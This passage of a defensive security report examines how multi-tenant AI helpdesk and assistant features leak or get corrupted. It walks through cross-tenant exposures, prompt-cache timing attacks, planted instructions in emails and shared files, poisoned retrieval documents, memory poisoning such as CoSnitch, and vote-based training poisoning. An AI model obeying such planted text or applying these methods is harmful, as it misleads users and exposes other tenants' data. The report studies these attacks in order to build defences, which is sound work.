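Nearly four in five searches will then return nothing, even though the retailer has plenty of suitable tickets. The software would have to fetch 500 chunks to expect five usable ones, and it would have to fetch more whenever another furniture company joined the service.

This failure is easy to miss because it leaks nothing and produces no error message. The support worker sees no similar tickets and assumes none exist. It affects small tenants most because they own the smallest share of the store. There is also a risk that an engineer investigating the complaints will find that search works well with the filter off and leave it off.

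The solution is to give the database the tenant condition with the query, a technique called predicate pushdown. The database then ranks only the retailer's own chunks, so other tenants' data cannot push them off the list. Arceo and Narsing report that recall stays at 1.000 at every size with databases that support this, although their tables give measurements only for filtering after ranking. They recommend keeping the later filter as well. If the database fails to apply the tenant condition, the second filter will still remove other tenants' chunks, and the user will get a poor answer instead of someone else's data. A separate index for each tenant also solves the recall problem, but the vendor then has to run many indexes.

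### Where the gate stops

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on the login system matching each user to the right tenant, every document carrying a correct ownership label that nobody can change later, and the database applying its filters faithfully. Their tests used a stand-in for the login system, so they don't show whether a real one would match users to the right tenant. If a ticket has the wrong label, the gate will release it to the wrong tenant every time.

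An assistant that keeps a long conversation in its context may go on using a document after the user has lost access to it, unless the software rechecks the user's permissions at every turn. The guarantee does not cover insiders at the vendor, a compromised server, or attacks that infer data from timing or caches.

The gate also does not block instructions hidden in documents that the user is allowed to read. An email like the one in EchoLeak would pass because it is in the victim's own mailbox, and a malicious ticket would pass because it belongs to the retailer. The gate does limit the damage, since the planted instructions can reach only the retailer's data, not that of every company on the helpdesk.

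### A separate copy for each tenant

A vendor could avoid sharing by giving each tenant its own model, database and memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a design in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*. Their tenants were three departments of one organisation: human resources, finance, and research and development. They asked each department's model for the other departments' secrets and report that no prompt succeeded, but they do not say how many prompts they tried.

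Their headline figure, a 92% defence success rate, comes from 55 other tests that involved no prompts. The 35 attempts to obtain database passwords compromised two databases, and two of the 20 log entries visible to a tenant exposed data that they should not have contained. Comparing this 92% with Arceo and Narsing's 100% does not show that separate copies are less safe, because the two studies tested different things. Arceo and Narsing assumed that the login system worked and did not test passwords or logs, so their system could have the same weaknesses.

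The results show that separating the models leaves other parts of the system shared. The departments had separate databases but shared a logging system, and engineers often log the text of requests to help them find faults. A vendor that isolates its databases but writes every tenant's prompts to one log has recreated a shared store, probably with weaker access controls than the original.

The other half of the design, "burn-after-use", deletes documents and conversations when a session ends. Zhang and colleagues give an average success rate of 76.75%, but one of its four components is an assumption that half of what appears on screen could be captured. The other three come from tests. Files stayed on the user's device in 3 of 30 trials, mostly because something interrupted the program. Server-side deletion failed in 4 of 30, and the timer failed in 2 of 10. Across these tests, deletion succeeded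 in 61 of 70 trials, or 87%. The failures are ordinary software faults, and some could probably be fixed by resending the deletion request until the server confirms it. Until then, a vendor that promises immediate deletion can't be sure it has happened.

Separate copies are also expensive. According to Zhang and colleagues, the hardware for one instance of a large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bank might pay that, but a furniture retailer on a standard helpdesk plan won't. For most shared software, the realistic choice is a shared model behind a gate, perhaps with separate databases for customers who need them.

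### Checking everyone who will read the answer

The condition for secure retrieval covers only the permissions of the user who made the request, but an assistant often writes for someone else. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Position* that checking only the requester's permissions is a basic flaw in how companies deploy AI.

In their main example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob that contains a hidden request for a confidential figure. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox and puts the figure into the draft. This passes every permission check because Alice is entitled to read her own mailbox. She reviews the draft, but the figure is disguised as an innocent detail, so she sends it.

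Recognising malicious requests would not reliably solve this, because an honest request can look the same. If Alice's manager had asked for the figure, the assistant should have supplied it. The difference lies in who receives the answer, so Bhatt and colleagues propose to check the permissions of everyone who takes part. If $U$ is the set of participants, the second condition becomes

$$P(u,d) = \text{permit} \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

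The participants in an email are the sender and all the recipients, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, they are everyone who can open it. If any participant isn't allowed to read a source, the assistant must leave it out or ask Alice for explicit consent to use it. An assistant that sends messages without review must always leave it out.

Consent of this kind is more useful than reviewing a finished draft, where Alice can't spot a disguised number. She can answer the question "Bob cannot open this sales report. Use it anyway?" The protection would weaken if the question appeared ten times a day, because people soon learn to click through such messages.

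This rule would severely limit the helpdesk. The shopper is a participant in every reply but has no right to read internal notes or other shoppers' tickets, so an automatic reply could draw only on the shopper's own ticket and public help articles. That would remove much of the reason for searching past tickets, though the retailer could recover part of the benefit by turning useful cases into public articles. Zendesk's option to draft replies from restricted articles breaks this rule. The option may be sensible for a repair guide, but the administrator's decision covers every future reply, including replies to people who have planted instructions in their tickets.

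The rule prevents leaks by keeping the secret out of the model's context, so it works even if the model follows every malicious instruction it receives. It does not prevent other harm, such as a false answer or an unwanted refund.

### Models trained on restricted documents

Fine-tuning makes permissions harder to enforce. A search engine can check whether a user may see each document when they ask a question, but a model's parameters mix together what it learned from all its training documents, with no label to show which one an answer came from. If a company fine-tunes a model on its personnel files and gives it to all staff, a warehouse worker might learn about pay policy by asking, possibly through a paraphrase that matches no sentence in the files.

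Bhatt and colleagues find the usual remedies too weak. Removing names and account numbers still leaves business plans in the data. A filter on the model's answers can recognise a credit card number, but it can't tell whether a remark about strategy came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy is a training method that mathematically guarantees a limit on the influence of any single record. But a confidential project may appear in hundreds of related records, and they argue that protecting all of them together would degrade the model too much for it to be useful.

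Their alternative is to let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person is cleared to read every document used to train it. The model then cannot reveal anything from those documents that its users were not already allowed to read.

This creates a trade-off between documents and users. Suppose that the retailer has three employees and four documents. Ana, Ben and Cara can all read the returns guide. Ana and Ben can read the repair manual and the supplier prices. Only Ana can read the salary table. The retailer could train any of these models:

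| Who may use the model | What it may learn from | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cara | Returns guide | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Ana and Ben | Returns guide, repair manual, supplier prices | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Ana | All four documents | 1 × 4 = 4 |

If a fine-tuned model must serve every user, it can train only on the few documents they are all allowed to see. Training it on every document would limit it to the one person with access to them all. Scoring each option by the number of users multiplied by the number of documents favours a model between these extremes. Under that option, the user Cara has no fine-tuned model and has to use a general one.

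The employees and documents form a graph with a line from each person to each document that person may read. A permissible model corresponds to a biclique, a group of people and a group of documents in which every person connects to every document. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the biclique with the most lines, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their program collects all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds any other people who can read all those documents. It discards groups below a minimum size and chooses the one with the largest number of people multiplied by number of documents. This should work well in a typical company, where a few access lists govern most of the documents. If an administrator has already chosen the model's users, the program only has to select the documents that all of them can read.

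The product is a crude measure of value because it counts the salary table and the returns guide equally, although one may be far more useful for the task. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important users and documents more weight as a future improvement.

Permissions also change. If Ben moves to another department and loses access to the supplier prices, he must also lose access to the model, or the retailer must train a new one without those prices. Bhatt and colleagues leave this problem to future work, along with the problem of access lists that were wrong from the start. Wrong lists are a serious risk because many companies have never examined theirs closely.

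According to Bhatt and colleagues, Microsoft has built a first version of this method into Copilot Tuning, a product with which large companies fine-tune models on their own data. This shows that the rule is practical enough for a commercial product. They do not report how many documents or users a typical customer has to exclude, which would be the best evidence of how much the rule limits customers. The rule is also stricter than necessary, since it forbids many models that would never reveal anything. It makes most sense for documents whose exposure would be serious, and less sense for large numbers of routine repair notes that are restricted only because somebody forgot to share them.

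Under this rule, a model that serves two retailers may not be trained on either one's private tickets, because neither retailer's employees may read the other's. Zendesk strips identifying information from tickets before training, which by Bhatt and colleagues' standard lowers the risk but provides no guarantee.

### Asana's exposure in 2025

A software fault can expose one tenant's data to another without prompt injection or any other attack, as happened at Asana, which sells software for planning projects. On 1 May 2025 Asana released a server for the Model Context Protocol so that customers could connect AI assistants to their Asana data. On 4 June it discovered that the server could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. In a quarterly report to investors that year, Asana blamed "a flaw in the implementation" of the feature. It told customers, in a notice quoted by UpGuard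 (2025), that the exposure did not result from a hack or malicious activity.

The fault seems to have been present from the first day, so it lasted about five weeks. Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers (Security Boulevard, *SaaS Security Alert*, 2025). The data at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, but only those that users of the new server had permission to access. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data.

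Asana took the server offline on the day it found the fault and corrected the code, but it was slower to explain the problem. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status messages, shows that the company described the shutdown as maintenance on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Asana notified customers that same day, twelve days after finding the fault. It then asked them to check what they had recently accessed and delete anything that belonged to another organisation.

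That request may have been hard to carry out. A user who opens another customer's project on a screen will probably notice, but an assistant that retrieves the project may mix a few facts from it into a summary, and the user has little reason to suspect where they came from. UpGuard reports that customers could ask for logs of what their users had requested through the server. Those logs are a better starting point than users' memories.

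The case is also a reason for caution about Arceo and Narsing's perfect score. Asana hasn't said publicly which check failed, but the company already had permissions in its main product and still exposed data through a new route to the same records. A vendor therefore has to retest the tenant boundary for each new connection. A simple way to do this is to create two test tenants and try to read one's data from the other.

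### Shared caches

Even if no documents pass between tenants, they may share the system that runs the model. A model processes a context by computing intermediate values for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same words, the server can store the values for those words in a key-value cache, or prompt cache, when it processes the first request and reuse them for the second. This saves a lot of computation in business software, where thousands of requests begin with the same vendor instructions.

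The first word of a response arrives sooner when the beginning of the request matches something in the cache. Although the cache doesn't send one customer's text to another, someone who sends a guess and receives an unusually fast response can conclude that another customer recently sent a request with the same beginning. Security engineers call this a side channel because the information leaks through the system's behaviour rather than its output.

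In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a model on their own hardware and tried to reconstruct other users' prompts through a side channel from a shared cache. On average, they recovered all or part of the prompt 95% of the time with no prior knowledge, and 99% of the time when they knew the template around the user's input. On the hardest set of 180 prompts, with no prior knowledge, they recovered 56 completely and 102 partially, and needed thousands of requests for each.

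The attack was much easier when the researchers knew the template, and they recovered the user's entire input in 170 of the same 180 prompts. In one example, 60 requests revealed a person's gender, age, weight and height. This is the worrying case for shared software because all of a product's tenants use the same template, and some may be able to work it out.

Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud service, where an attacker's guess may go to a different machine from the victim's request and so miss the cache. Heavy traffic also made the attack less effective, because new requests pushed old ones out of memory. A vendor can make the attack harder still by limiting how many requests a customer may send.

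Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). To check for shared caches without touching anyone's real data, they sent long strings of random letters from one account and timed similar requests from another. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared at least one cache among all their customers. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model, while the chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation. After the researchers disclosed the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 review of hosted models, still cites this audit, so part of the public evidence on commercial providers is two years old.

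Providers now document clearer boundaries. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, for example, states that each customer project has its own cache for Anthropic's Claude models, which no other project can use. This protects the helpdesk vendor from Google's other customers, but it may not protect the vendor's tenants from each other. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines a similar gap in relays, which are companies that pass their customers' requests to a model provider. The provider separates caches by the identities it can see, so if a relay sends every request under its own identity, its customers share one cache.

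A helpdesk vendor that uses a single account for all its tenants is in much the same position as a relay, though the risk is probably lower because a tenant usually can't control the whole prompt or time the model's response precisely. The vendor still can't rely on the provider's promise of isolation alone and has to find out which identity reaches the cache. *KeyPooling* also warns that a test that finds no sharing is ambiguous, because the caches may be separate or the lookup may have failed that time.

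The direct solution is to separate the cache by tenant. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that use the Model Context Protocol, recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant and that each component, including the cache, check the token before returning anything. Vendors that run their own models can do something similar with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that vLLM 0.9 added a field for this purpose called a cache salt, an extra value attached to a request. Two requests can share cached work only if their salts match, so the vendor can keep tenants separate by giving each its own salt.

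*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a separate cache slowed the service, lengthening the wait for the first word by 2.3–8.9% with a medium-sized model and 8.3–38.9% with a larger one. In one collection of conversations, 25% of the cached work could be reused between users and only 7% within one user's own requests, so most of the saving came from sharing between users. Separating caches by tenant should slow the service less than separating them by user, because colleagues can still share a cache.

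The same paper proposes a compromise: software checks each piece of cached text and shares only what it classifies as not sensitive. This recovers most of the speed, but the classifier will sometimes mistake a private sentence for a harmless one. On a helpdesk, a simpler division may be enough. The vendor's standing instructions are the same for every tenant and could stay in a shared cache, while everything after them, including the ticket, goes into a cache that only the retailer can use.

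## Poisoned documents and poisoned memory

A tenant filter limits the retailer's search to the retailer's own documents, but it doesn't check whether they are true. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and somebody adds a help article that gives the limit as 90 days. The AI feature may then quote 90 days to shoppers, even though nobody has changed the model.

### How a false document changes an answer

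A planted document changes an answer only if the store accepts it, the search returns it for the right question, and the model bases its answer on it rather than on the legitimate documents in the same context. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed the first condition and measured the other two. Their attacker could add texts to a collection but could not read it or query the model. For each of 100 factual questions per collection, the attacker chose a wrong answer and planted five texts that supported it. The three collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the system put the five closest matches into the model's context. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

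Weaker versions of the attack show that both conditions matter. On the first collection, texts that asserted nothing false succeeded on 3% of questions, even though the search returned them every time. Convincing false texts not adapted to the search succeeded on 69%, because the search missed about half of them.

The attack was easier than the size of the collections suggests, because the model sees only the five texts that the search returns. Planted texts took 89–100% of those places, leaving little other text to contradict them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the context. That seems slightly too strong for poisoning in general. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined three attack methods, one designed to need only a single document. Against an undefended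 system with a small open model, one planted document per question produced the attacker's answer 20–33% of the time, and five produced it 64–88% of the time.

### Falsehoods and instructions

The false help article reads like any other article and contains no instructions, so a filter for prompt injections won't detect it. Blocking it would require checking it against the retailer's real policy. False statements can also work better than instructions. When Zou and colleagues planted instructions to give the wrong answer in three collections, they succeeded on 62%, 93% and 71% of questions. False statements succeeded more often in all three, partly because the search returned them more often.

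In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of document on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their attacker is an employee who can save files in SharePoint, the company's shared document store. In their example, a saleswoman writes a false report of falling sales, while her manager's genuine report shows growth. When a director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with a link to each, which gave the director good reason to be suspicious. The researchers count this as a failed attack. When they added an instruction to the false report to disregard other documents, Copilot presented only the false report. Further instructions made it omit the citation or refuse to answer.

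Filtering out instructions therefore still helps against a document like this one. With the instruction removed, the document visibly contradicts an honest one instead of silently replacing it. This helps only if the search also finds an honest document on the subject.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues report delays, but no success rates. With 100 to 500 honest documents in the store, the main attack took effect 74 to 406 seconds after the false report appeared. Copilot kept using the report for about 42 seconds after it was deleted. But if someone pastes the answer into a new document, the false figures outlast the original, and the company then needs good source records to find the copies. Copilot has changed a great deal since 2024, but the ReLeak attacks showed that it was still following instructions in strangers' emails in 2026.

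### Newer models and more realistic collections

The basic attack still works on a system without defences. In their November 2026 paper, Wei and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against GPT-4o with five planted texts per question, and it succeeded on 98%, 95% and 88% of questions in the three sets. But GPT-4o and the two open models they tested all date from 2024, so these results can't show how well the best models of late 2026 handle conflicting documents.

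The attacks are harder to carry out on realistic collections. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions. The attacks did well on the standard sets and much worse on the expanded ones, but the defences still failed to provide robust protection. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier attacks worked only on documents too short for the system to split into chunks. Vendors shouldn't rely on chunking for protection, because it wasn't designed as a defence and attackers can adapt to it.

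The test questions are a bigger problem. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), robustness tests commonly use public sets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which ask about general knowledge. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 82–94% of the questions correctly with no documents at all, slightly better than the 81–91% with ordinary retrieval from a clean collection. A model that already knows the answer has some protection against a false document. Models lack this protection for questions about the furniture retailer's returns policy, which they did not learn in training, so the published results for defences are probably too optimistic for business software.

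### Who can write to the store

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add documents. In multi-tenant software, whether an attacker can do so depends on who they are and how the product fills its search index.

| Writer | Way into the store | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper using the public form | A ticket, which later searches may return once it is solved | Index the staff's replies without the shopper's words |
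| A guest, such as a supplier invited to one project | Files and comments in the shared project | Keep guests' content out of searches elsewhere |
| An employee | Help articles, shared files and internal notes | Require a second person to approve help articles |
| A connected application | Automatic copies of wiki pages, order notes or websites | Import only from pages that few people can edit |

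The public form is the easiest route for poisoned documents, and a shopper can send enough tickets to outnumber the genuine documents on a narrow subject. An employee needs fewer documents because a help article carries more authority than a ticket. Connected applications are another route, and they are easy to overlook. The helpdesk may record every imported page as coming from "the wiki", although hundreds of people can edit the wiki and only a few can publish help articles.

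If all tenants share a store of reference material, one false entry can reach every tenant. Tenant filters don't prevent this because every tenant is allowed to read the entry.

### How memory prolongs an attack

A poisoned document affects an answer only when the search returns it. If the AI feature has persistent memory, a single visit to a malicious page can add a false note that may still influence answers weeks later.

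In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which content enters an agent's memory. They found that designing agents to write and retrieve memories more aggressively, which makes memory more useful, also makes them easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks, probably because those defences inspect content from outside, whereas a saved note comes back as the assistant's own record of what the user wants.

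The weakness is common. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about the user, and defensive prompts helped inconsistently. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 multi-session tasks. All five were vulnerable, but the later effects varied substantially, so a vendor can reduce the damage by choosing its memory system carefully. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking each memory before saving it works much less well when an attack goes beyond a plainly false entry, for example when the harm comes from a combination of entries or appears only in a certain context.

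Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, including one security vendor. Free tools make the buttons easy to produce.

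The study is good evidence that memory poisoning has spread beyond research, but it provides almost no evidence of how much harm the technique does, because its figures cover only attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants saved the memory, how many users clicked, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot.

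Exploiting the CoSnitch flaw required even less from the user. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how Copilot Personal, the consumer version, could save an attacker's instruction to its memory while summarising a web page. The user received a normal-looking summary. The instruction would have survived a password change, a forced logout and re-enrolment of the device, because none of these standard responses clears the assistant's memory. In one demonstration, the researchers planted a memory that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. An employee who relied on Copilot's advice might have postponed an urgent update.

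Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used it. According to TechRadar, Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, but the rating covers a chain of three weaknesses, one of which let an attacker steal email, so it is a poor measure of the memory problem alone. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a similar attack that put business users at risk, in which an attacker could take over the long-term memory of the enterprise version, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

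### Answering from separate groups of documents

An ordinary retrieval-augmented system puts all the retrieved documents into one context, where a single planted document can influence how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense called RobustRAG. It divides the documents into groups, gets a separate answer from each and combines the answers, so a planted document can corrupt only its own group's answer.

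For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG combines the answers by majority vote. Suppose the retailer's search finds five documents about returns, and each forms its own group. The clean documents give the limit as 30 days, and the poisoned ones give it as 90.

| Poisoned documents | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 90 days |

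To prove that an answer is safe, Xiang and colleagues count only the votes from honest documents. If $v_1$ is the number for the most popular answer, $v_2$ the number for the runner-up, and $k'$ the number of poisoned documents, the attacker cannot change the result as long as

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

With one poisoned document, the honest documents give a lead of 4, which is more than the 1 poisoned document. Two poisoned documents would still be outvoted three to two. With three, the lead is only 2, so the guarantee fails and the attacker wins. The guarantee therefore fails once half the documents are poisoned, even under ideal conditions, and sooner if the honest documents disagree or don't answer the question. This is a serious limitation for a helpdesk, where perhaps only one article states the returns policy, so a single poisoned ticket would tie the vote.

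Counting votes doesn't work for free text, because "30 days" and "within a month" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest. On questions about recent news, with one poisoned passage among ten and a small open model, this cut the success rate of planted false facts from 80% to 15% and raised correct answers from 16% to 72%. Without an attack, it scored 71% and the undefended system scored 69%. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that nothing an attacker wrote in one passage would make the answer wrong. With five poisoned passages out of ten, they could prove this for none. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer.

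Later tests showed a much larger loss of correct answers. Wei and colleagues got the results below by testing Llama 3.1, a small open model, on Natural Questions with five retrieved documents per question. Each of the last two columns gives the share of correct answers, then the share of answers the attacker wanted.

| System | Correct without attack | One planted document | Five planted documents |
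|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 61% / 22% | 30% / 64% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 50% / 15% | 29% / 58% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 75% / 4% | 64% / 20% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 78% / 3% | 68% / 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% / 3% | 77% / 5% |

RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 23 points without an attack, and even with one planted document it gave fewer correct answers than a system with no defence. With five planted documents it was nearly useless, as expected from its own theory. The other three systems compare the documents with what the model learned in training. Astute RAG groups consistent statements from both sources and chooses the most reliable group, while TrustRAG first discards clusters of suspiciously similar documents.

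Wei and colleagues' ShieldRAG gets a separate answer from each document, then searches again for evidence about each candidate answer. The second search excludes the documents that produced the candidates. The model filters the new evidence and combines it with its own knowledge to write the final answer. For five documents, this can take 13 model calls instead of the usual one, so a helpdesk might reserve it for questions about refunds or safety.

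ShieldRAG's strong results depend on conditions that a helpdesk may not meet. The researchers planted at most five documents per question, so ShieldRAG could remove many of them by excluding documents from the second search. Without this exclusion, the attacker's share rose from 5% to 19%. An attacker who planted more documents could presumably fill the second search as well. ShieldRAG also benefits from the model's general knowledge. Without the step that writes this knowledge down, correct answers fell from 77% to 68% and the attacker's share rose to 14%. That step would contribute little on a question about a private returns policy.

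Wei and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. An attacker who knew the settings of ShieldRAG's filter and could revise the planted texts ten times raised the success rate from 20% to 27%. The increase is modest, but the test targeted only the filter.

### Weighing sources by reliability

A majority vote gives a shopper's ticket the same weight as an approved help article. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) favors the more reliable source. It gets an answer from each document and uses a second model to check each pair of answers for contradictions. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents rank higher.

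This would settle the tie between the returns article and the single poisoned ticket in favour of the article, if the article ranks higher. But three poisoned tickets that agree with each other would still outweigh one article, because the size of the set matters more than its rank. Shen and colleagues' second method draws samples of documents, choosing reliable ones more often, so one reliable source can outweigh several less reliable ones.

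ReliabilityRAG tested its first method with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained planted instructions. On Natural Questions, an undefended system fell from 67% correct to 31% when the planted document ranked first and 41% when it ranked last. With the defense, accuracy fell from 66% to 60% and 65% respectively. Without an attack, the defense lowered accuracy by less than one point before rounding. Its formal guarantee requires that the attacker control no more than a fifth of the documents and that the second model rarely misjudge contradictions. Even then, the chance of keeping a poisoned document is very small only when there are many documents. If the second model made no mistakes, the method would work against any number of poisoned documents below half.

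The two papers differ on whether a document's search rank is good evidence of its reliability. RobustRAG ignores rank because attackers can manipulate it, while ReliabilityRAG uses it because web search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. A helpdesk's search has not had that work behind it, and PoisonedRAG showed that planted texts can easily reach the top of a similarity-based search. The retailer would do better to weigh sources by who can write them, placing approved articles above staff notes and staff notes above shoppers' messages.

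Even good credibility scores offer limited protection. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tested two earlier methods that reduce or remove the influence of less credible documents, and both performed substantially worse as the share of misinformation rose.

### Asking users to confirm memories

Assistants can also ask the user before saving a memory. This would probably have exposed the CoSnitch attack, because a user who had asked only for a summary would have seen an unrelated instruction waiting for approval. The marketing buttons are harder to catch because the user has clicked the link, so the request to save the memory appears to come from them, and a note that a company is a trusted source looks harmless. The confirmation message should therefore show the exact text of the memory and the page or link it came from.

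A vendor could ask users to confirm only the memories saved while outside content is in the context, and let the assistant save the rest automatically. This would keep confirmations rare enough for people to read. Confirmation would do little against the harder attacks in MemPoison, though, because a person who reviews innocent-looking entries one at a time can't see what they do together. If several support workers share one memory, an administrator should approve new entries, because one worker's mistake would otherwise affect everyone's answers.

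Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view saved memories, delete them one by one or turn off the memory feature. Varonis says most users never look at their memories and many don't know the feature exists, so these controls mainly help people who already suspect a problem.

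## Poisoned training data

The retailer can delete a false help article or clear a false note from an assistant's memory. But if a vendor has already trained a model on that text, the vendor has to go back to an older model or train a new one.

Text reaches a model's training data by three main routes, each open to different people. The last row of the table covers the base model, the general-purpose model on which a vendor builds its features. Most software vendors don't train their own.

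| Training data | Who can add to it | Who trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' votes, prompts and usage records | Any user of any tenant | The software vendor |
| Data sets for fine-tuning | Contractors, data suppliers, and staff whose documents go into the set | The software vendor or a tenant |
| Web pages behind a base model | Anyone who can publish on the web | The company that built the base model |

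The vendor has the most control over the first route, since it decides whether to train on its customers' votes. It has the least control over the third, because it usually can't inspect the web pages used to train a model it rents from another company.

### Shared models and separate models

If the helpdesk vendor trains one model on votes from all its tenants, a worker at one furniture company who keeps approving bad drafts can worsen the drafts that competitors receive. The tenant filter on the search index doesn't prevent this, because it only stops documents from crossing between tenants, and the votes change model parameters that all tenants share.

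Giving each tenant a separate model confines the damage to that tenant. The same worker could still mislead colleagues, but other companies would be unaffected. Access-limited fine-tuning, which lets people use a model only if they may read its training documents, confines poisoning in much the same way, although it is meant to prevent leaks. Many vendors will prefer a compromise, tuning a shared model separately for each tenant. This confines any fault introduced by the tuning to one tenant, but a fault in the shared model still affects all of them.

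A malicious user's votes make up a much smaller part of the training data in a model shared by a million users than in a small company's own model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this dilution protects the shared model much less than one would expect.

### Votes from ordinary users

Many AI features show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each answer. A developer can train the model on these votes so that it produces more answers like the ones users approved. This seems safer than training on text that customers wrote, because the model writes every answer and users only vote.

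In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could change a model's output with only prompts and votes. The MIT team simulated the whole process with open models of about 7 billion parameters and a public collection of ordinary feedback, and did not attack any commercial service. Their simulated attacker worded prompts so that the model would sometimes produce a planted statement, then voted for the statement when it appeared.

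They began by measuring an upper bound. For this test they wrote the poisoned examples straight into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. With 200 such examples in a set of 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Many developers had assumed that training on votes changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge, and this result refutes them. It is a ceiling, though, and the results for ordinary users are lower and much less even:

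| What the user tried to plant | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

In the multiple-choice test, the model only had to choose between the planted sentence and one other. Shoppers ask open questions, so the right-hand column is closer to real use. By that measure, the attack mostly failed to plant facts. A preliminary run reached 16%, but needed 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the training set.

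The result for code is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the program insecurely, so training only had to make it do so more often. By the same logic, an attacker would struggle to teach a helpdesk model an invented returns policy but might more easily make it offer refunds too readily, since it already offers some.

The effect also depended on the training method. With a second common method, it was only 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% on open-ended ones. The researchers call this comparable and conclude that the weakness is not specific to one method. That conclusion is fair, but the second method clearly resisted the poisoning better, and a vendor choosing between the two would want to know why.

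Diluting the poisoned data helped little. With 100 poisoned examples of false news among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time in the multiple-choice test. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If they are right, a vendor that adds a thousand honest tenants to a shared model gains many votes on unrelated subjects but hardly any that would correct the planted claim.

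### Gmail's spam filter

Spammers have tried to poison the training data of Gmail's spam filter. The filter learns partly from users' reports of whether a message is spam, and those reports affect filtering for other users too. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

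Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, useless.

Bursztein gives no figures for how far any of the four attempts moved the filter, so the case is evidence only that attackers will try. A spam filter is also much simpler than a language model, and spammers profit directly when it fails. But other businesses have motives too, such as the 31 companies that Microsoft caught trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. They would presumably have liked to plant them in a shared model, where they would last longer and reach more customers.

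### Counting poisoned documents

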